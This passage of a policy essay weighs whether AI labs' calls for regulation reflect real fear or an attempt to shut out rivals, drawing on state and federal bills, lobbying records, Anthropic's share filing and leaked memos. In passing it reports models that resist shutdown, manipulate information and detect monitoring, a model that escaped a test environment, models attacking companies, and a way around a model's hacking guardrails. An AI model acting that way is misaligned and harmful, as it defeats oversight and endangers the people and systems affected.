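Nobody knows C very precisely either. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls estimates of compliance costs "notoriously unreliable". In the paper, three chatbots played compliance officers, and two of them projected that a Californian rule on risk assessments would take 400 to 580 hours of work in the first year, against an official estimate of 120. Chatbots' guesses don't prove the officials wrong, but real costs could well be several times the official estimates. If the invented tests cost five times as much, the large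 firm would still pay only 0.5% of its revenue, while the firm just above the line would pay nearly 20%.

### California's thresholds

SB 53, the California law that Anthropic supported, has two thresholds. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million and has additional duties, according to the law firm Goodwin's guide, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

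The exemption for smaller companies that Amodei cited against Sacks is therefore only partial. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, notes in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report. For the smaller ones, this mostly means stating when they released a model, what it is for and how people may use it. Such a report is affordable for any company that can pay to train a frontier model.

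The law's history is more revealing than its final text. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill once set the revenue threshold at $100 million and required independent audits from 2030. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators raised the threshold to $500 million and dropped the audits. If the heavier duties cost $20 million a year, the higher threshold would spare a developer with $200 million in annual revenue from spending 10% of it on compliance. Dropping the audits helped the companies that the law still covered, including the biggest labs.

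A lab that wanted regulation to protect it from start-ups should have fought to keep the lower threshold. Amodei says Anthropic instead proposed an early version of the exemption for small firms. But Anthropic's most threatening competitors are OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese labs, and proposing an exemption for small firms doesn't show whether Anthropic wants rules that would hold those larger rivals back.

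The law also costs the big labs little. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a large developer can be fined at most $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of the hypothetical large firm's revenue. Supporting SB 53 therefore cost Anthropic little, whatever its reason for doing so.

New York's RAISE Act has the same two thresholds as SB 53, as Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows. Both laws include any later fine-tuning or modification of a model in its computing total. A small company that adapts another company's very large open-weight model might therefore count as a frontier developer, although its revenue would be too low for the duties on large frontier developers to apply.

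### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require certain companies to keep the ability to cut off users and shut down their AI systems. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability.

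The bill applies to a company only if it earned at least $500 million from the AI technology in the previous calendar year and the computing power used to develop the system was worth more than $100 million. The company must also operate the technology and offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar.

These conditions fit OpenAI and Anthropic well, but not a developer that only posts a model's weights for others to download. A rich company that gives its models away could also fall outside the bill, which counts only revenue from the technology. As introduced, the bill would mostly burden the closed labs, which is close to the opposite of what a lab trying to shut out competitors would want.

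That could change after enactment. The bill requires the department to update its definitions within 90 days and every year after that. The department would have to consider the burden on small businesses, but also how developers make their weights available. If it extended the shutdown duty to open-weight models, their makers couldn't comply. Few voters follow such rulemaking, and Stigler's theory predicts that companies with a lot at stake will do well in it.

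The penalties also weigh more heavily on the smaller companies that the bill covers. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. A company at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue earns about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would be nearly 15 times that. Anthropic's annualised revenue of more than $65 billion in July comes to about $180 million a day. If an order stopped all its sales, Anthropic would lose less by paying the fine than by obeying, at least until the government went to court. The department would have to consider a company's culpability and good faith when setting a fine, but the bill doesn't list size as a factor.

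The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face incident, partly because it excludes tests. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released one of the models. A government lawyer could point out that the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been on general sale since 9 July. The lawyer could add that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and OpenAI's test environment was plainly no longer controlled.

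By the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a page that tracks the bill, lists 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and no recorded votes. Moran was the only cosponsor in July. The other 11 signed between 15 September and 19 October, after Amodei and Altman had called for a slowdown. The gap partly reflects the August recess, but it is also consistent with the idea that the executives' alarm persuaded some legislators whom the incident alone had not.

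A separate bill failed in the Senate, where John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul blocked it on 16 September (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) makes it sound as if a majority had voted the bill down.

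Lieu wanted Congress to pass the House bill before the new members arrived in January. House Democrats had already elected him caucus chair, so he will have more influence over the agenda if the bill doesn't pass by then. Giella (2026) recalls in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority, but thinks he might have to reconsider on AI legislation because it has support in both parties.

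### Anthropic's proposals on testing and open models

In June, Anthropic proposed a rule that would cost the labs much more than SB 53. A qualified outside body would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei compared the scheme to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft.

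The proposal's tests are largely a fixed cost, which Anthropic could bear more easily than a smaller competitor, but the power to block releases could cost Anthropic weeks of sales. Amodei asked for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which would reduce that risk without removing it. His list did not include strict liability, which would have given a big lab less advantage.

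By the end of July Amodei had also set out Anthropic's position on open-weight models. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an analysis by a London law firm, says the company did not ask for a ban and regards open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. It wanted three things:

- compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed
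- tighter limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China
- action against industrial-scale distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the outputs of another's

Critics called this regulatory capture disguised as national security. They argued that only large labs could afford the compliance costs, and that open development would quietly end. Anthropic answered that testing should depend on a model's capability and that smaller developers should be exempt. Mishcon de Reya considered this a genuine attempt to meet the objection and "the right structure", but thought AI labs shouldn't set the thresholds alone.

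The reply works for small developers whose models are weak. It works less well for an open-weight developer near the frontier, because the same test is harder for an open model to pass. A closed lab can count its filters and monitoring towards a pass, whereas an open model has to be safe without them. This difference in treatment can be justified if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, because it then reflects a difference in danger and the public benefits. But if the threshold is so low that it covers models no more dangerous than what people can already download, the public loses competition and gets nothing in return. Only the second case would be regulatory capture by the narrow definition, and the same statute could lead to either one, depending on where it sets the threshold.

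Anthropic's other two requests fit the moat explanation better. They would burden Chinese developers, who make many of the strongest open-weight models, but would burden Anthropic very little. An exemption for small firms would not change that. Mishcon de Reya also found the complaint about distillation awkward coming from an industry that had been sued for training on allegedly pirated books, and remarked that objecting to capability in the wrong state's hands "is not a safety argument". That remark seems too strong, since someone who fears AI-assisted attacks has reason to care who could launch them. Still, the 2026 request that best suited Anthropic's business is more likely to be one of these two than the testing rule.

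The firm objected on practical grounds that the attack in the Hugging Face incident came from a closed lab, and that safeguards on commercial models hampered only the defenders. Robert Trager of Oxford University still told Kahn and Forlini that he expected governments to restrict open models with advanced hacking skills. Such restrictions would benefit closed labs, even though one of them caused the accident.

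### Has alarm paid?

Anthropic is the best case for this question because it warned loudly about Mythos in April and the government responded within weeks. In early June, Trump signed an executive order inviting labs to give the government access to new models for 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order explicitly barred its use to create a licensing system.

Later that week the government imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, the version with guardrails that Anthropic sold to the public. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's guardrails against hacking. According to Kahn and Forlini, the controls forced Anthropic to disable both models for everyone, including its own employees, presumably because it couldn't reliably separate foreign users from American ones. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic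 had strengthened Fable's safeguards and agreed to help build a shared system for grading jailbreaks, tricks for getting past such safeguards.

At the revenue Anthropic had reached by the end of July, two weeks of sales come to about $2.5 billion. The loss must have been much smaller, because the controls applied to only two of its models and some customers would have waited. But it was probably still more than Anthropic could have expected to gain that year from any law that burdened start-ups.

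OpenAI said that, around the same time, the government asked it to hold back the initial release of GPT-5.6 Sol, which became widely available only after talks about its safeguards. Officials denied that they were running a licensing system.

In September Amodei and Lehane both responded by asking for compulsory federal rules rather than playing down the danger, and Amodei's warnings grew stronger. In April Anthropic had little reason to think that officials would let it write the rules, since the administration's AI adviser had publicly accused it of fear-mongering. Frightening the government in the hope of guiding it would therefore have been an odd strategy, though one can read the events that way, with Anthropic losing control and then trying again with a more sympathetic audience in mind. The moat explanation also doesn't predict that a lab's leader will sound more worried after restrictions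 on the lab's own products, as Amodei did.

The events of June were a less painful lesson for Anthropic than they first appear, though. Officials acted after Amazon had found a specific fault, so Anthropic may have concluded that its guardrails, not its warnings, had caused the trouble. Its revenue kept rising, and it gained a role in writing a standard that other labs may have to meet, which is a small example of what its critics accuse it of wanting.

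The labs may also have asked for formal rules after June to protect themselves from the government, without thinking of competitors. Officials had just shown that they could take a product off the market without a statute written for the purpose, and any company facing that risk would prefer written criteria and a right of appeal. Even the harsh Kill Switch Act would let a company ask the department within 48 hours to reconsider an order, require an answer in five days and allow the company to go to court. This makes requests from the second half of 2026 weaker evidence of moat-building than similar requests from 2023.

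If the aim was a federal law, alarm had not produced one by the end of November. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, cites a September Associated Press survey of Congress in which members of both parties expected no AI bill to advance. Senator Mark Warner said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Arguably, Congress had already had such a moment in July. Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's former chief of staff, said he had never known an industry or a chief executive to ask for regulation, although toymakers asked for it in 2007, when he was in the House.

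A company with such a plan might be willing to wait for the new Congress. But the longer the supposed plan takes to work, and the more it costs in the meantime, the less likely it is that a company would have chosen it over just selling its product.

### Sacrifices, and when they are cheap

A sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity if it would hurt a company that was bluffing more than one that wasn't. This matters more than the size of the sacrifice. Anthropic's withdrawal of its models in June is not evidence of sincerity, because the government forced it. Earlier, Anthropic voluntarily limited Mythos to about 50 companies and gave up sales by doing so. But scarcity can also make a product look more desirable, as critics said of GPT-2, and a company short of computing power may not be able to serve everyone anyway.

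The cost of OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face incident is also hard to estimate, because Altman said so little about it. A pause costs little if the company needs to stop for repairs anyway, can use the idle chips to serve paying customers, or has already trained the next model it plans to sell. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 44 days after its disclosure, so the pause evidently didn't prevent it from launching a flagship model that summer.

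A lab also loses little by pausing if its rivals pause too. Suppose a lab is three months ahead of its nearest competitor. If it stops alone for a month, its lead shrinks to two months, but if both stop, the lead stays at three and neither loses customers to the other. An offer to slow down if everyone else does is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, especially from the leader, which would keep its lead. A conditional offer may still be the right policy, since a sincere lab that stopped alone might only put a less careful lab in front.

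The kind of slowdown also matters, because a speed limit that applies only to the most advanced systems holds back the leader and lets the others catch up. Amodei's November proposal to prevent full recursive self-improvement looks like such a limit, since it would bind whichever lab came closest to automating its own research. If that lab was Anthropic, he was asking for a rule that could seriously harm his own company, though the company has not had to operate under it.

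### Evaluators with desks

Anthropic's most concrete sacrifice in 2026 was to give outside evaluators access without waiting for anyone else. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, Anthropic reported giving six METR staff access like an employee's. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

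Desks and badges for six people cost almost nothing. The greater risk to the company is what those people might find. A company with something to hide has more to lose than an honest one, so the arrangement is informative, but any power the company has to redact the findings reduces that difference. In early November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be true, but a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would give the same reason.

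METR still published conclusions that Anthropic probably didn't entirely welcome, two weeks before the company's shares began trading. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and judged that the company's August report had understated the acceleration. But investors may have liked the news that the models were improving so fast.

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, doubted in September that the scheme could work. In banking, which Amodei gave as a precedent, supervisors sit beside employees because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked who would pay Anthropic's evaluators. He argued that they wouldn't be independent if the labs' backers paid them well, and that they would eventually apply for jobs at the labs if they earned a fifth as much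 as the employees beside them. He thought the most likely model was Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to check Enron.

METR and Redwood Research took no fee for their work on the Hugging Face incident, which partly answers the question about pay but not Karpf's worry about careers, or his point that Anthropic can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it likes. Karpf also objected that Amodei wanted the government to make the whole industry do the testing that Anthropic already does. Such a rule would cost Anthropic less than anyone else, so asking for it isn't a sacrifice. Letting outside investigators in before any rule existed was a modest sacrifice, and it became smaller when OpenAI made a similar arrangement in November, with the right to redact confidential information and ask for delays.

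### The listing that went ahead

Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he says, but his best-known line is about a sacrifice Amodei did not make: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Anthropic was preparing its share listing when Amodei called for a slower pace, and the listing went ahead ten weeks later.

The listing is fair evidence about priorities but weaker evidence about belief. A listed company answers to shareholders who want growth, and a chief executive who feared a commercial race above everything else might have avoided that pressure at the time. But Amodei thinks it matters that a careful lab stays at the frontier, which takes enormous amounts of money, so he could regard the listing as part of the safety plan. Delaying it might not have slowed anything either, because Anthropic could already raise plenty of money privately. Still, his position would justify almost any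 commercial decision, and the listing alone doesn't show whether he adopted that position because he found it convincing or because it suited the company.

OpenAI didn't list its shares that autumn, but that wasn't the sacrifice Karpf wanted either, since the company had already been aiming for 2027.

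## Compare public statements with lobbying, filings and private records

An AI company's lobbyists talk to legislators' staff, its lawyers write to investors, and its executives write to each other. If what they say about regulation differs from what the company says in its blog posts and essays, the difference is evidence about its motives.

The three explanations predict different lobbying behavior. A lab that wants rules to hold back its competitors should push for them at least as hard in private as in public, because its advantage depends on the wording of the law. A lab that sincerely fears AI should also push for rules in private, but care less about which companies they burden. A lab that mostly wants to look responsible should praise regulation in public and resist it in private.

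If a lab quietly fights regulation, that counts against the moat explanation, because a rule the lab has prevented can't protect it from competitors. Critics often call such opposition proof of regulatory capture, and they may be right if the public ends up with weaker protection.

Private messages are the strongest of these records, because their writers usually didn't expect outsiders to read them. Positions on named bills, political donations and share prospectuses come next. Lobbying disclosures are the weakest, because companies reveal little in them besides what they spent.

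### Lobbying disclosures

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report every quarter how much they spent, which lobbyists they employed, and which bills and subjects they lobbied on. They don't have to report whether they supported or opposed a bill. Chief executives can also stay out of the disclosures, because a person generally has to register as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for a client.

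Anthropic and OpenAI both spend far more on federal lobbying than they used to. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's rose from $560,000 to $1.02 million. Quartz (2026) reported new records for both in the second quarter, $1.97 million for Anthropic and $1.2 million for OpenAI. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an October 2026 investigation by the watchdog group POGO, put the combined third-quarter total for Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter.

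OpenAI's July disclosure and Amodei's September essay both fell in that third quarter. The two labs' combined spending had also risen by 23% in the second quarter, before the Hugging Face incident, so there is no sign of the change in trend that we might expect if the labs had set out to turn the incident into legislation. This comparison is rough, because the third-quarter figure includes Nvidia, whose chief executive opposed the slowdown. A company can also start a new campaign without spending more, by giving its existing lobbyists a new subject.

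Companies that play down the danger spend at least as much on lobbying. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company. That is nearly twice what Anthropic and OpenAI together spent in the second quarter. Issue One (2026), which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted $41.8 million from 11 technology companies and trade associations in the first half of the year, about seven times what the two labs spent. Gold also reported that AI labs were lobbying on antitrust. That fits Amodei's public request for a waiver, so the labs seem to have raised the same issue in private as in public.

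Nvidia's case suggests that a company can win major policy changes without stoking fear. The US government had stopped it from selling its most advanced AI chips to China, which cost it an estimated $50 billion in sales. According to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, Nvidia raised its yearly lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million, and its CEO, Jensen Huang, met President Trump several times. Trump relaxed the ban in July 2025 and lifted it in December. Huang's meetings may well have mattered more than the lobbying spending recorded in the disclosures.

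The same problem arises with Altman's visit to Washington in the week after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that he was there to push for the speedy rollout of OpenAI's latest model. He told a reporter that the incident hadn't really come up. If these accounts are right, Altman had a chance to tell legislators about a frightening accident and instead tried to get his product out faster. That is hard to reconcile with a plan to exploit the incident to shape regulation. It also fits poorly with the alarm he expressed on O'Shaughnessy's podcast, although someone can be shaken by an accident and still want to sell the next model.

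### Positions on named bills

A company's position on a bill is better evidence than its total lobbying spending because it shows which side the company took. But a company can welcome a law after helping to weaken it, or leave a trade association to oppose it.

The three most relevant state bills are California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 1047 would have required developers of very expensive models to hire outside auditors every year and to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which require less, became law in 2025. The table also covers federal override, in which Congress would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

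| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal override of state law | Compulsory outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then said the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs | Endorsed it before it passed | Criticised an early version; welcomed the law once signed | Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws; accepts override by an equally strong federal law | Proposes compulsory outside testing |
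| OpenAI | Opposed | Didn't endorse it; asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Welcomed the law once signed | In favour | Open to compulsory testing; accused of fighting state audit rules |
| Google | Opposed | No endorsement | No clear public position | In favour | Opposed SB 1047, which required them |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step once signed | An alliance it belongs to called the bill unworkable | In favour | Opposed SB 1047, which required them |

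Anthropic's record is the most favourable to regulation, but the company also weakened SB 1047. In July 2024 it asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to limit the state's power to punish developers before any harm occurred. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted much of this. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. A company seeking protection from competitors would have had good reason to keep the agency, because established companies are well placed to influence a specialised regulator. But removing it also lightened Anthropic's own regulatory burden, so the request is weak evidence about the company's sincerity.

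OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier models. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that OpenAI, Meta and a16z opposed state rules in general because a patchwork of laws would make compliance difficult. This complaint is reasonable, but a company that makes it may want either one strict national law in place of fifty inconsistent ones or a weak national law that overrides strict state laws. Anthropic's condition that the federal law be at least as strong as its own proposal rules out the second aim. OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's position in September 2026, when it endorsed four California bills while asking Congress for mandatory rules.

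That same week, Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, accused OpenAI of doing the opposite in the states. He wrote that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the reverse. As an example, Axios reported, he said OpenAI had tried to weaken or block bills in Massachusetts and other states that would have required outside audits.

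OpenAI told Axios that it was working on safeguards that governments had yet to require, including a formal policy for reporting serious AI incidents to the public. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, admitted that the company didn't have such a policy yet and called this "the big issue". Neither statement answered the charge about audits.

Bores has reason to dislike OpenAI, because its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that had opposed Bores's run for Congress. But outsiders can partly check his claim, because Massachusetts, unlike the federal government, makes lobbyists declare whether they supported or opposed each bill. A lobbyist who only asked for weaker wording could still declare a neutral position, so testimony and proposed amendments would be better evidence.

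If Bores is right, OpenAI was willing to let evaluators in voluntarily but not to let a state compel it. That would fit a company that wanted credit for openness while keeping the power to end it. A company trying to use regulation to hold back smaller rivals would more likely support mandatory audits, since they burden small companies more, unless the bill covered only the largest labs.

OpenAI had faced a similar accusation before. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. That month he also said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's planned AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days. In June, Billy Perrigo used documents he had obtained from the European Commission to report in *Time* that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the law. OpenAI had argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 shouldn't automatically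 count as high-risk, and the version the European Parliament approved that month didn't classify them that way.

The documents are less damning than the headline. OpenAI sent its main paper in September 2022, eight months before Altman testified. He could sincerely have wanted licences for dangerous future models while thinking that GPT-3, which mostly produced text of uneven quality, didn't need one. Still, OpenAI resisted a rule that might soon have applied to it, then asked for another that didn't yet exist. A company that wanted to look responsible without accepting new constraints would do the same.

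### Two studies of how AI companies influence policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) looks for patterns across the industry. In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone who worked at a company developing general-purpose AI at the time. They showed the experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most.

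Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and the selective release or withholding of information in nine. Influence through the high status of technical experts and executives came up in seven, as did influence over the media.

Most of the experts feared that the industry would get weak regulation or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of them doubted this was happening. One said that AI developers weren't trying to use regulation to keep out competitors because they hadn't yet succeeded commercially. The other said that barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model cost a billion dollars.

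The first of these reasons is out of date, given Anthropic's sales in 2026. The second still counts somewhat against the claim that labs fear start-ups, but not against the claim that they fear Meta or the Chinese labs, which can afford to train large models and give them away. A former congressional staffer also described something close to a moat, saying that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up.

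Wei and colleagues also write that many companies that support regulation in public are "much less supportive in private". Perrigo's report is one of the two sources they cite for this, so their claim doesn't independently confirm his. Their interviews still support the general point that companies try to shape what officials talk about, and publicising a frightening incident is one way to do that. They chose their experts partly through personal referrals, so the counts show which worries were common in these circles, not how often companies used each method.

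In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied news articles instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and disregarding existing laws, and looked for them in 100 articles. They had collected 25 of these themselves. The other 75 were Reuters articles from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, each around an international AI summit.

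Two people read each article separately. They recorded the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, so they discussed every disagreement until they settled on a final list of 249 instances. The low initial agreement suggests that the categories leave much to the reader's judgment.

They also recorded the arguments that companies and officials used to justify their actions. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15%, and appeals to the national interest came third. None of the 11 recurring arguments was that AI is dangerous and therefore needs rules.

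If frightening people about AI were the industry's main way of influencing regulation, the tactic should have appeared in the study, especially as the first period included Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, where governments discussed catastrophic risks. The study does include a different appeal to fear. Some of the companies' appeals to national interest warn about falling behind in an AI race, but companies use those warnings to argue against regulation.

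The study could still have missed the kind of influence that critics allege:

- The articles end in March 2025, before Anthropic's espionage report and all the incidents of 2026.
- To narrow down the Reuters articles, the researchers kept only those with certain words in the title. The words included "OpenAI", "Meta" and "Google", but not "Anthropic", "safety" or "risk".
- One of the 27 mechanisms is playing down AI's risks, but none is exaggerating them.
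- The researchers looked for arguments that supported capture, and a reader who thinks of capture mainly as deregulation might not record a call for stricter rules.

The sample is also small. If 4% of all such Reuters articles contained an argument from danger, a random sample of 75 would have about a 5% chance (0.96⁷⁵) of containing none. The study is therefore good evidence that such arguments were uncommon in this kind of coverage, but weak evidence that nobody used them. For example, two companies could rely on fear while the rest of the industry complained about burdensome rules.

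### Campaign money

AI companies and their leaders had given more than $180 million to campaign groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The donors it names include OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, Brockman, and a16z's Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

That total combines money from donors with opposing aims. Brockman and a16z funded Leading the Future, which opposes candidates who favour strict state regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards on AI. Anthropic's donation contradicts the claim Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, made to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", though most of it may be.

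Anthropic's donation shows that it wanted regulation enough to pay for it, which is more than the commercial explanation requires. But either fear of AI or a wish to burden rivals could explain the donation. Brockman, OpenAI's president, was paying to defeat supporters of state regulation in the same election season that OpenAI asked for mandatory federal rules. He gave as a private citizen, and one can consistently prefer federal law to state law, but it is hard to see his donations as part of a plan to frighten the country into regulating AI.

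A donation's purpose can also be hard to see. Advertisements against Bores focused on his former job at Palantir, which supplies software to immigration authorities, rather than on his AI bill. Some political groups don't have to name their donors, so published totals leave out any donations they haven't disclosed.

### What Anthropic told investors

Under American law, investors can sue a company over a material false statement or omission in its share prospectus, and the company usually can't escape liability by showing that it made an honest mistake. If executives thought their public warnings were false, one might therefore expect the prospectus to leave them out.

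*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity'* (2026), the company mentioned models that resist being shut down or manipulate information. It also said it had trouble assessing its models' safety because they sometimes behave unexpectedly and can tell that someone is monitoring them.

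The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is also unusually long. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts it at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta when it went public. But the risk section for Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker that isn't known for predicting catastrophe, was 50,400 words long.

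The length is weak evidence of belief because a company can lose a lawsuit for leaving out a risk, but hardly anyone sues over a warning that turned out to be unnecessary. Lawyers therefore include remote dangers whether or not the executives worry about them. After Amodei had published essays about catastrophe, leaving it out of the prospectus would have been reckless.

The differences between the filing and the public warnings are more informative. In September Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. In the passages Ortutay quotes from the filing, Anthropic gives no timeframe and says only that AI systems "could" take harmful actions on their own. Yet Anthropic had reported months earlier that its models had attacked real companies. American courts have sometimes found that a company misled investors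 by describing something that had already happened as merely possible. Anthropic had hardly concealed the incidents, but someone who read only those passages would get a milder picture than someone who read its blog.

The filing also bears on whether Anthropic expected to gain from a crisis. According to Ortutay, the company warned that rapid development could hurt its business by leading to safety incidents, "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". It treated a serious incident at any frontier lab as a threat to itself. The moat explanation assumes that Anthropic would benefit instead, but a section on risks isn't where a company would describe expected benefits. If Anthropic believed that regulation would protect it from competitors, it would be more likely to say so in its description of its business and competitive strengths.

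Commercial pressure is plainer in the filing than in most of Anthropic's public warnings. The Straits Times reports that the company called the returns on its safety spending unclear and stressed that it must keep releasing models to stay competitive. The founders' letter in the same document is more inspiring and says they started Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Both accounts can be true, but the need to compete explains more of what the company did in 2026.

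OpenAI has no comparable public document, because it doesn't have to publish its confidential draft until shortly before it starts selling shares to investors. Once the draft is public, its account of the Hugging Face incident will be the most useful passage to check.

### Court exhibits and leaked messages

Private messages can show what a company's leaders say when they aren't addressing the public. But lawyers choose exhibits that hurt the other side, and leakers choose messages that support their own view. Executives also know that a court may read their email, so they may discuss sensitive matters by phone.

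The richest source is Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Papers that became public in January 2026 include a journal that Brockman kept in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit. He asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. He also wrote that it would be a lie to tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit if they turned it into a company three months later. OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers took the entries out of context. The entries are good evidence that Brockman thought about money, but they don't show that he doubted AI was dangerous or that he wanted regulation to restrain rivals.

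An older email from the same dispute is more relevant. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman about an article that warned against publishing powerful AI for anyone to use. He agreed that openness could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system, and said OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to success. He thought sharing everything was a good way to recruit people in the meantime.

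The remark about recruitment shows that OpenAI's public openness was partly a tactic, and critics of closed models can quote it. But the email also shows that OpenAI's leaders discussed the danger of open models in private, when they had no product to protect. By 2023 Sutskever was saying that OpenAI had stopped sharing its work more because of competition than safety. Fear of open models seems to have come first, with competition becoming an additional reason later.

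The *New Yorker* article about Altman that Scott Alexander quoted drew on Amodei's private notes from his years at OpenAI. In them, Amodei worried that OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft undermined the company's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-minded rival that was close to building human-level AI. He made this complaint about his own employer privately, and it closely resembles what he later said in public.

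In a leaked memo from March 2026, Amodei told employees that the Trump administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had supported AI regulation and hadn't donated to Trump. The administration had just ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use it for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei also called OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon "safety theater". He apologised for the memo's tone after The Information published it.

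That memo presents support for regulation as something that had lost Anthropic friends in Washington, not as a clever investment. This is modest evidence against the moat explanation. It would be stronger if he had written to one trusted colleague, because a chief executive who writes to a large staff has to expect a leak and wants to look principled to employees even if nothing leaks.

No message seems to have surfaced in which an executive treats harm to open-weight developers as a reason to back a rule. This is only weak evidence against a plan to use regulation to hurt them, since Musk's lawyers were looking for broken promises about the nonprofit rather than for OpenAI's lobbying strategy. If there were a 10% chance that such a message would be public by now given a plan, and no chance without one, its absence would reduce the odds of a plan by only a tenth.

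### Rehearsing the day after

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 9 October 2026) reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. They expected the public to turn on the industry and its leaders, and Democrats in Congress to move fast to shut AI down.

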